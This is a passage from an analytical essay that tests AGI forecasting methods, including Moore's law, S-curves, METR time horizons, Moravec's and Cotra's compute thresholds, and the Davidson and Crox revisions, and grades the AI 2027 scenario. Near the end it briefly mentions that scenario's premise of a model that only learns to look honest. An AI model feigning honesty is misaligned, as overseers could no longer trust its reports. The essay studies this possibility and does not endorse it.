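The two laws give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. If orders for chips collapsed, a forecaster using Moore's law would expect prices to keep falling on schedule, while one using Wright's law would expect them to stall. Wright's law is more useful in such cases, but only if production causes prices to fall. Falling prices may partly cause the production instead, since people buy more of whatever gets cheaper, and Lafond and colleagues cite technologies that improved a good deal with little added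 production. A long run of accurate forecasts doesn't settle which causes which, because both laws would have produced the same forecasts.

### Sixty years of Moore's law

Moore's law is the trend AGI forecasters cite most often, but its record is less smooth than commonly thought. In the 1960s Moore tracked several quantities, including the cost per transistor, the number of pins and the speed of the logic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall in *Forecasting AI Progress* that only after several years did it become clear that the number of transistors was the one following a nice curve. The trend was therefore to some extent selected from several candidates at the very start.

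Moore's 1965 forecast extended five years of data by ten years. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives such a forecast a variance of 30K². If transistor counts were as noisy as transistor prices, for which they estimate a K of 0.24, a typical error would have been a factor of 3.7. In 1975 Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two, which cut the predicted growth over the following decade from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. People now quote the revised law, so its good record begins after the largest correction to it.

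*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) reports that the two-year doubling had predicted transistor counts with reasonable accuracy since 1975, and that the number of calculations per unit of energy had doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. But some of the later accuracy came from engineers working to the industry's roadmap, and a hindcast can't show whether the trend would have continued without their effort.

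The curve also can't show how much effort it took to sustain the trend. Fisher and Severini cite the 2020 economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years and points to the end of Moore's law as a sign of a wider slowdown. If progress equals research effort multiplied by the productivity of that effort, a steady rate of progress requires twice the effort about every 13 years. The curve looks the same whether engineers find each doubling of transistor counts easy or need an ever larger workforce to achieve it. Once companies stop adding researchers, growth slows, and a forecaster who looked only at transistor counts would have no warning.

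### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Kurzweil expected transistor counts to level off but didn't think this would end exponential growth in computing. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. A new technology takes over as the old one flattens, and each S-curve is steeper than the last, so overall growth remains exponential. The long history of computing gives this account some support. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long spans, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

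Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves, thinks the cascade will level off too. He argues that everything under competitive pressure eventually reaches a natural limit, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Much of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's research. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take.

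The mathematics explains how two people can read the same data so differently. The usual S-curve is the logistic function

L(t) = A / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

where A is the ceiling, M is the midpoint, when growth is fastest, and W sets the speed. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the function is almost exactly A × e^((t − M)/W), an ordinary exponential. In that stretch, the data reveal W but not A and M separately. Someone could double the ceiling, move the midpoint later by 0.69 × W, and get the same early curve.

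With a two-year doubling, W is about 2.9 years. When such a series reaches a tenth of its ceiling, a little over six years before the midpoint, the exponential is only 11% above the S-curve, which is less than a single year's noise of 20%. By the midpoint the exponential is too high by a factor of two, and soon afterwards it is useless as a forecast. So a forecaster may get clear evidence of a ceiling only after growth has begun to slow.

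Modis's own forecasts have the same difficulty. He fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use in the early 2000s, and it levelled off at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini compare this with internet use in the United States, which is about 92% and still rising. The comparison is fair only if Modis also meant the United States. He had also called his figure notional and warned that new data could change the curve. But internet use was an easy case, because a percentage of people can't exceed 100. Nobody knows the ceiling for machine intelligence, or whether the relevant ceiling is below or far above human ability.

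Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, counted the notable AI systems developed since 1950 and fitted a sum of logistic S-curves to the counts, one for each wave of AI. They estimate that the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and expect it to decline around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation appears. They got similar dates from the number of AI papers.

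There are good reasons not to rely on these dates. The data end in 2023, just before the supposed midpoint, when the ceiling is still hard to estimate. Counting systems or papers also measures activity in the field rather than what its machines can do. And Kurzweil could accept the whole analysis, since he expects a fundamental innovation to start the next S-curve, a possibility that Jin and colleagues leave open.

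Walsh gives another reason why improvement might level off. If each generation of an AI system gained only half as much as the one before, it could keep improving forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. He also makes a mathematical objection that applies to both camps. Whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Anyone can count transistors, but plotting machine ability requires choosing a unit first.

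### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR's choice of unit is human working time. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI model attempt the same tasks. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, this time to the chance of success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (d / h)^β)

Here d is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as d increases. When d equals h, that chance is one half.

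The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original time horizons for the model as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These values imply a β of about 0.58, which puts the horizon for 95% success at just under two minutes. The gap matters for AGI because few employers would keep a person who failed at half of their work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to METR's graph on these grounds, and adds that it covers software development rather than general intelligence.

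METR revised its tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, removed or repaired tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes. The estimated doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with about seven months for the whole series since 2019.

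These figures are compatible because they describe different stretches of a curve that has been getting steeper, but a forecaster has to pick one. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there takes 7.4 doublings, or 1.8 years at the fastest rate, 2.6 at the middle one and roughly four at the slowest.

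Farmer and Lafond's results give some reason to prefer the slow estimate, unless there is a separate reason to think that the rate has changed. In their data, forecasts improved when based on more past years, up to the 16 they could test properly, as one would expect if each technology kept a constant rate. Their formula also shows that a rate estimated from only two years of data becomes the larger source of error in any forecast more than two years ahead.

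*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and connects it with reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing, because companies can multiply a small budget several times over in a year but not a large one. Readers can judge this causal argument before the predicted slowdown by looking at what companies spend.

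### Where METR's measurements run out

The individual points on METR's curve are also uncertain, and David Rein of METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy". In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which shortened some recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the fastest rate. The noise is far larger than that. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Its ends are 3.7 doublings apart, which is about eleven months of progress at the fastest rate and around two years at the slowest.

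The cause is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. METR places a model's horizon between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, so if the model solves nearly everything, a wide range of horizons fits the results about equally well. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

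Marcus replies that the tasks have run out only at a 50% success rate, and that they leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. This is a fair point about the measurement, and METR does publish 80% horizons. But it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to extend the 50% curve, because the newest points on that curve are only lower limits.

A more basic objection is that the tasks may not resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and very few penalise a single mistake. Witkin also argues that the people whose times set the scale are too few and too close to METR's own circle. If their times are wrong by a constant factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same, but errors mainly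 in the long tasks would also change the slope.

Newer evidence is mixed. In April 2026, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a test in which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. This suggests the real horizon for well-specified programming is far above 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmarks overstate the horizon for work in general, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's curve would predict.

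METR has also tried measuring AI progress in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best two models made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Easy gains were scarce because the agents started from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

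These results could all be correct. A model may rebuild a long program when it can check the program's behaviour at every step, yet add little to work in which most ideas fail. If so, there is no single curve of ability to extend, and the forecast date for AGI will depend on which kind of work the forecaster plots.

In November 2026, METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, after more than two months of access to the company's data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, and ruled out faster growth in computing as the explanation. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in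 the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

If METR is right about the cause of the faster growth, a random walk with constant drift is the wrong model for the years ahead. But METR cautions that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

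The report also makes the trend harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, and that with public models alone one could still argue that the underlying pace hadn't changed. Moore's forecast concerned chips that anyone could buy, whereas a forecaster who extends the newest AI trends has to rely partly on data that only the companies and their invited guests have seen.

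The cost curves have the better record. After a decade of steady data, a forecaster can reasonably say that a given amount of computing will cost about a thirtieth of today's price in ten years, give or take three to five years. METR's series is too short for a comparable test. Neither kind of series includes an AGI, so hindcasts can't show that a machine becomes generally intelligent at some point along the curve. Walsh adapts an image of Vinge's, writing that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess", to argue that more speed need not make a machine generally intelligent.

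## Testing the threshold: how much computing would AGI need?

Most estimates of how much computing AGI would need start from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a well-known estimate in 1998, and Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, built a far more elaborate one in 2020. Both are old enough to compare with what has happened since.

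### Moravec's figure for the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot builders had written programs that do similar work. The retina detects edges and movements at a million points, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

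1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its computing power at 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, and that the programs are very efficient. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He wanted programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together.

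Moravec found support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess with the power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were ten times as powerful as Moravec believed, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would explain the match equally well.

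Moravec had also changed his threshold before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that he had once compared switching operations in brains and computers and arrived at 10^12 operations per second, which he first wrote up in 1974. His colleagues, whose computers ran at about a million operations per second, thought this horribly pessimistic. His 1998 figure was 100 times higher, and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16, three years later, was 200 times higher than that. The highest of these estimates is about 14 doublings above the lowest, so the choice between them shifts the forecast date by about 14 years if computing doubles every year and about 29 if it doubles every two.

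To get his own date, Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost $1,000, since he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they were cheaper than people. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so 26.6 doublings remained. The doubling time had been 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be about 12 months when he wrote. The price would reach $1,000 in 2030 at the slower rate or 2017 at the faster one. Moravec expected suitable computers in the 2020s, and home computers with the full 100 million MIPS before 2030.

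Moravec also gave a reason to think that enough hardware would lead to intelligence. He blamed decades of little progress in AI on weak computers. From 1960 to 1990, a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS, because research groups bought cheaper machines as prices fell rather than faster ones. Once the available power began to double every year, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer cars. He concluded that AI improves as fast as researchers' hardware does, and he expected machines to match people even at their strongest skills within another half century.

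### What happened when hardware caught up

Grace (2015) found that Moravec's forecast of hardware prices was fairly close to actual prices. His curve implied that capacity for a billion arithmetic operations per second would cost about $1 by 2015, and she estimated $3. After 17 years of extrapolation, actual prices were therefore 1.6 doublings, or roughly two years, behind the curve. His curve reached the brain's level around 2020.

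Large machines reached Moravec's speed for the brain sooner. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts the training of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, at about 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). A computer working at Moravec's speed would need 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to do that many. OpenAI trained the model in far less time, so its hardware must have been many times faster. Moravec had thought that nobody would tie up a computer worth tens of millions of dollars to build one artificial person, but AI companies now spend far more than that on a single model.

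GPT-3 wasn't an AGI, but this doesn't refute Moravec. He expected the hardware in the 2020s and machines that match every human skill by about 2048, which leaves more than twenty years for somebody to write the software. His defenders could also say that the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain and that the true threshold is higher. A sceptic would say that no amount of hardware is enough without some further idea. All three explanations are consistent with computing having passed 10^14 operations per second without producing AGI.

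Moravec's more general claim, that more hardware would bring more ability, has held up better. According to Alexander, the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from more computing, in the form of giant data centres. This is a serious point in favour of people who trust trends, although no AGI appeared at the level of computing Moravec had calculated.

Moravec's threshold also leaves out training, even though he expected manufacturers to train their robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them. His figure is the speed needed to run a fully trained mind, but a human brain runs for many years before it can do an adult's work.

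### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She centred her estimate on how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that introduced her work, she warned that the work might well contain errors and asked people not to share its conclusions too widely.

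Nobody knows the answer to her question, so she looked in biology for amounts of computing that might be close to the answer and called them anchors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, counts six anchors.

| Anchor | Computing needed to train transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain performs from birth to the age of 32 |
| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | What it takes to train a neural network with the brain's processing power, in three versions |
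| Genome | What it takes to train a network about the size of the human genome |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Moravec's speed a brain performs about 10^23 operations by that age, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Anyone who combined the lifetime anchor with Moravec's figure should therefore have expected transformative AI in 2020. This threshold was too low, at least for the algorithms of the time.

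Cotra put most of her weight on the three neural network anchors. In simplified form, they calculate the threshold as

training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the computing the model uses for each second of thinking, which Cotra based on the brain. D is the number of examples it has to learn from, and she estimated it from experiments that show how a network's need for data grows with its size. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of activity it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. If a model is guessing the next word in a text, its developers find out almost at once. If it is running a company, they might have to wait a year.

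A year has about 32 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from one second to one year raises the threshold by 7.5 orders of magnitude. Alexander argues that METR's measurements rule out the shortest horizon, since models already manage most tasks that take people a few seconds and aren't AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon describes how quickly training provides feedback. Developers still do much of the training by having models predict the next word, and these models can now complete tasks that take people hours. This could equally be evidence that training with short horizons produces more capable models than Cotra expected.

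The evolution anchor has the best argument for sufficiency, although it sounds the strangest. Evolution did produce human intelligence, so a search of that size has been enough at least once. For simplicity, the anchor counts only nematode worms, which are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. It also leaves out the computing a programmer would need to recreate the environments in which animals lived and died. The lifetime anchor has no such argument for sufficiency, because a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

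Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low. This gives a probability for each threshold in a range, which reflects her uncertainty better than a single estimate for the brain would. The range is wide, since the evolution anchor exceeds the lifetime anchor by well over 15 orders of magnitude. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the neural network anchor with a horizon of hours to days would give almost the same dates. He can't tell whether the method worked or Cotra was lucky.

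### How soon would there be enough?

Cotra then estimated how much computing developers would have for training one model. This depends on how much they are willing to spend and how many FLOP a dollar buys. Better algorithms also help, because they reduce the computing needed for the same result. Multiplying spending, FLOP per dollar and the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, which can be compared directly with a threshold stated for 2020 algorithms.

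She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and its cost to double every two years until 2040. After that, she expected spending to grow more slowly until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy. For algorithms, she relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who had retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. They stopped training each one when it did as well as AlexNet, the 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

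Cotra thought this rate was probably too fast for her forecast. Researchers had worked directly on image recognition, a narrow problem with a clear score, but they couldn't do the same for a transformative model that didn't exist. She therefore assumed slower progress of about 30% a year, which halves the computing needed about every two and a half years. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that many readers would want to change her assumptions.

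The combined model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, according to Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022). Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) rounds the model's median to 2050 and gives her own updated median as about 2040. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy called the forecast from her model the most informative available, but said its many uncertain assumptions count against its reliability.

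### Davidson's revision and Crox's report card

In Cotra's model, people do all the research until transformative AI arrives. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI models start helping earlier. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as a model that can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold every year, developers would need about seven years to achieve that increase. Davidson expected about three, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, because models that can do 20% of the tasks would speed up the research. Adding this effect moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

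The revision adds nothing new about the threshold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson took his threshold from Cotra's method, and that Epoch AI did the same for its own model, GATE. Any agreement among the three models on how much computing AGI needs should therefore count as a single estimate.

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using newer data from Epoch AI. In Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close. But algorithms improved 3-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, which explains about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.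 Cotra had started from the rate of improvement at matching AlexNet, which was low because the task was easy, and had then lowered it further.

The 3.6 figure is somewhat uncertain because it is also Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of physical computing alone, and Crox himself compared an expected growth of about 2.5-fold with a measured 12-fold. Either way, growth was much faster than the forecasters expected.

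Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives about 2030 with the right growth rates. Crox did get 2030, but he had also lowered the threshold. He guessed that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he put their training at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's model assumes that it takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to all of them. Starting from 2.5%, Crox got a threshold of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with 10^36 in the original model. He ran the model with each change separately and with both together.

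| Change to Davidson's model | Date when AI can do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower threshold only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox doubted that companies could keep up such growth, because training and running the best models would soon cost each company close to a trillion dollars. He therefore drew up three scenarios, two with slower growth. Across the three, full automation arrives between 2026 and 2035, with an average of 2030.

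Faster growth alone moves the date by five to six years, and the lower threshold alone moves it by eight. The growth rates come from measurements, but the 2.5% is Crox's guess, which he admits is hard to ground in data, and the six orders of magnitude are Davidson's estimate. So the correction to 2030 comes only partly from better data.

### What an error in the threshold costs

If effective compute grows by a factor r every year, an error of k orders of magnitude in the threshold moves the date by

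k / log₁₀ r years

Alexander estimates that AGI in Cotra's model would need about twelve orders of magnitude more computing than GPT-3. The table shows how long that increase would take and how much an error of five orders of magnitude would shift the predicted date.

| Growth of effective compute | Time for twelve orders | Effect of a five-order error |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years (Moore's law) | 80 years | 33 years |
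| 3.6-fold a year | 22 years | 9 years |
| 10.7-fold a year | 12 years | 5 years |

Starting from 2020, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take until about 2042 at the slower of the two yearly rates and 2032 at the faster. At 2.5-fold a year, Crox's figure for the original model, it would take 30 years, until about 2050, which is close to Cotra's median.

Misjudging the computing AGI needs by a factor of 100,000, or five orders of magnitude, is a huge error. Under Moore's law it would have shifted the forecast date by a generation, but at recent growth rates it shifts the date by about five or six years. Forecasters who expect AGI soon can therefore say, with some justification, that they don't need to know the threshold well. But if the threshold is twelve orders of magnitude away, the error is still 42% of the wait at any constant growth rate.

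Fast growth makes the threshold unimportant only if it also lasts until AGI arrives. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) argues that the exponential trends in computing and investment will probably continue until 2030, but that nervous investors, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy are among the things that could stop them sooner. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and 3.6-fold a year afterwards, it covers 12 orders of magnitude by 2033. If the true distance is 17 orders, it reaches the threshold in 2042, so the same five-order error now delays AGI by nine years.

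None of this tests the sufficiency assumption. Fast growth helps a little because it brings the higher thresholds within reach sooner, so people can see earlier what happens when computing passes them.

### Wrong compared with what?

Alexander calls Cotra's forecast about twenty years too late, although her median year is still a quarter of a century away. He bases this on newer data and on forecasters' current dates for AGI, which he places between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Some expert medians are still near 2050. If AGI does arrive around then, Cotra's date will look excellent even though she badly underestimated algorithmic progress, because she will also have underestimated how much computing AGI needs, and the two errors will have offset each other.

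Her probabilities make the forecast even harder to call wrong. Her model gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031. If it arrives by then, the result will favour a forecast of 50% over her model's by a factor of five. If it doesn't, the result will favour her model's forecast by a factor of 1.8.

Readers can already criticise how confident Cotra was. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had used single fixed numbers for the pace of algorithmic progress and of falling prices when she should have given each a range. The objection looks right, because with growth anywhere between 2.5-fold and 10.7-fold a year, covering twelve orders of magnitude takes between 12 and 30 years, even if every anchor is correct. A model that included this range would have given early dates a higher probability than the small one Cotra's model gave them.

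Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress is the clearest failure, but the test of it is indirect. Epoch AI measured how quickly the computing needed for a given performance had fallen in existing models, and it acknowledges that it had few data points and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. Cotra was estimating how quickly the computing needed for a transformative model falls. As she wrote at the time, nobody could observe that directly because nobody had trained such a model.

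The anchors are the hardest part to refute because there are so many of them. If training runs pass the median threshold and no AGI follows, a defender can switch to an anchor with a longer horizon, and then to the evolution anchor. Even a training run on the scale of evolution would not refute the model, since Cotra assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being too low.

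## What can be learned before the date arrives

A single deadline that passes without AGI is only weak evidence against forecasters who gave it a modest probability, but the evidence builds up with every further year. Suppose forecaster A has a median wait of five years, which means an even chance of AGI within that time, and forecaster B has a median wait of 30 years. Suppose also that each expects the same chance of AGI in every year that begins without one. That chance is about 13% for A and 2.3% for B. Their probabilities that AGI still doesn't exist after t years are

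A: (1/2)^(t/5)

B: (1/2)^(t/30)

The probability of no AGI after three years is 66% under A's forecast and 93% under B's, so both forecasters thought this outcome more likely than not. Dividing B's probability by A's gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4. A reader multiplies their earlier odds in favor of B by this ratio, so one who began with even odds should now give B a 59% chance of being the better forecaster. After ten years without AGI, the probabilities are 25% and 79%, the ratio is 3.2, and the reader should give B 76%. For these two forecasters the ratio doubles every six years, so it would take about 26 years without AGI to reach 20 to 1.

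A constant yearly chance also means that A can say "about five years from now" every year without changing the forecast. Someone whose predicted date keeps moving later may therefore be consistent, even if this looks evasive.

But a forecaster who extends a trend usually expects AGI around the time the curve reaches the threshold. Suppose A's probabilities form a bell curve centred five years ahead with a standard deviation of two years, and B's are centred 30 years ahead with a standard deviation of ten. Three years without AGI would then favour B by only 1.2 to 1, but ten years would favour B by nearly 160 to 1. The more precise forecast is much easier to refute, but the absence of AGI is only weak evidence against it before its date. Judging it sooner requires evidence other than whether AGI has arrived.

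### How AI 2027 did in its first year

Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to check early by predicting what should happen on the way to AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the AI company Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but says it is unfortunate that the company made no predictions for the time before then.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes many predictions that can be checked early. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI models take over all its programming and then develop into superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave each measurable prediction for 2025 a pace, where 1 means that progress kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. The table shows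 some of the predictions that included a number.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

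Overall, the forecasters put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario placed the rise to superintelligence in 2027, which was 21 to 33 months after publication. They adjusted this for the slower pace to about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and after allowing for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

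The 65% depends on how they averaged the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The average of all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred to average within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%, because they didn't want computing power to dominate the result.

The result for METR's time horizon at 80% success depends on which prediction is used for comparison. Progress had been 1.04 times as fast as on a typical *AI 2027* path in the forecasters' own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error. A reader who had relied on the published curve would call the forecast a clear miss.

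The forecasters graded their own work, choosing the categories, the averages and the explanations for the misses. In their favour, they published all their figures, admitted the error in the graph and preferred the least flattering average. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favourable. It found that everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, one month late. Since the scenario was then about six months old, the pace was a little over 80% of that forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies systematically compare influential forecasting models with results. The AI Futures Project is not an AI company, but nobody else had done the full comparison of its forecast.

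In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own calculations. The rise may be partly because the AI Futures Project had stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. The scenario's prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power in mid-2026 had not come true. Among the measured predictions, the largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey that the AI Futures Project had chosen showed no increase, and the group wondered whether it should have picked a different measure.

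In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026, and AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of that year. A typical path in the accompanying model also reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then. Anyone can look up a valuation, but METR may not have enough long tasks to measure such a horizon. The forecasters thought that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether the rise to superintelligence would begin in 2027.

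### What a correct prediction supports

Respondents to the *AI 2025* forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the companies trying to build AGI by a factor of about two. Because these errors are in opposite directions, it isn't obvious whether someone who learns both results should expect AGI earlier or later than they did before.

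Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later. But someone can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still predict a late date, because they think the scores have little to do with human-level AI. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize.

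A correct prediction can't settle a disagreement between forecasters who thought it equally likely. Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% chance that time horizons will reach a certain length by the end of the year, but only one believes that AGI will follow once horizons are long enough. If horizons reach that length, the likelihood ratio between the two views is 80 to 80, or 1, so the odds between them don't change. The result does favour both views, by four to one, over that of someone who distrusted the trend and gave the same outcome a 20% chance. Early successes therefore mostly support the trend. They support the assumption that long enough horizons are sufficient for AGI only if people who reject that assumption had predicted something different.

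Doubters can also be asked for such predictions. Sarma and colleagues suggest two results that should make people reconsider a late date: AI models completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The MirrorCode results of April 2026 arguably meet the first condition, at least for programs with a precise specification. A doubter who would not reconsider after either result should say what other result would change their mind.

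Some of a scenario's claims can't be graded early. In *AI 2027*, researchers can't tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest, and a reader of the grading commented that such claims about a model's motives can't be graded until something goes wrong. Other predictions were too easy to get right. The forecasters admit that one long passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

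### How to explain away a miss

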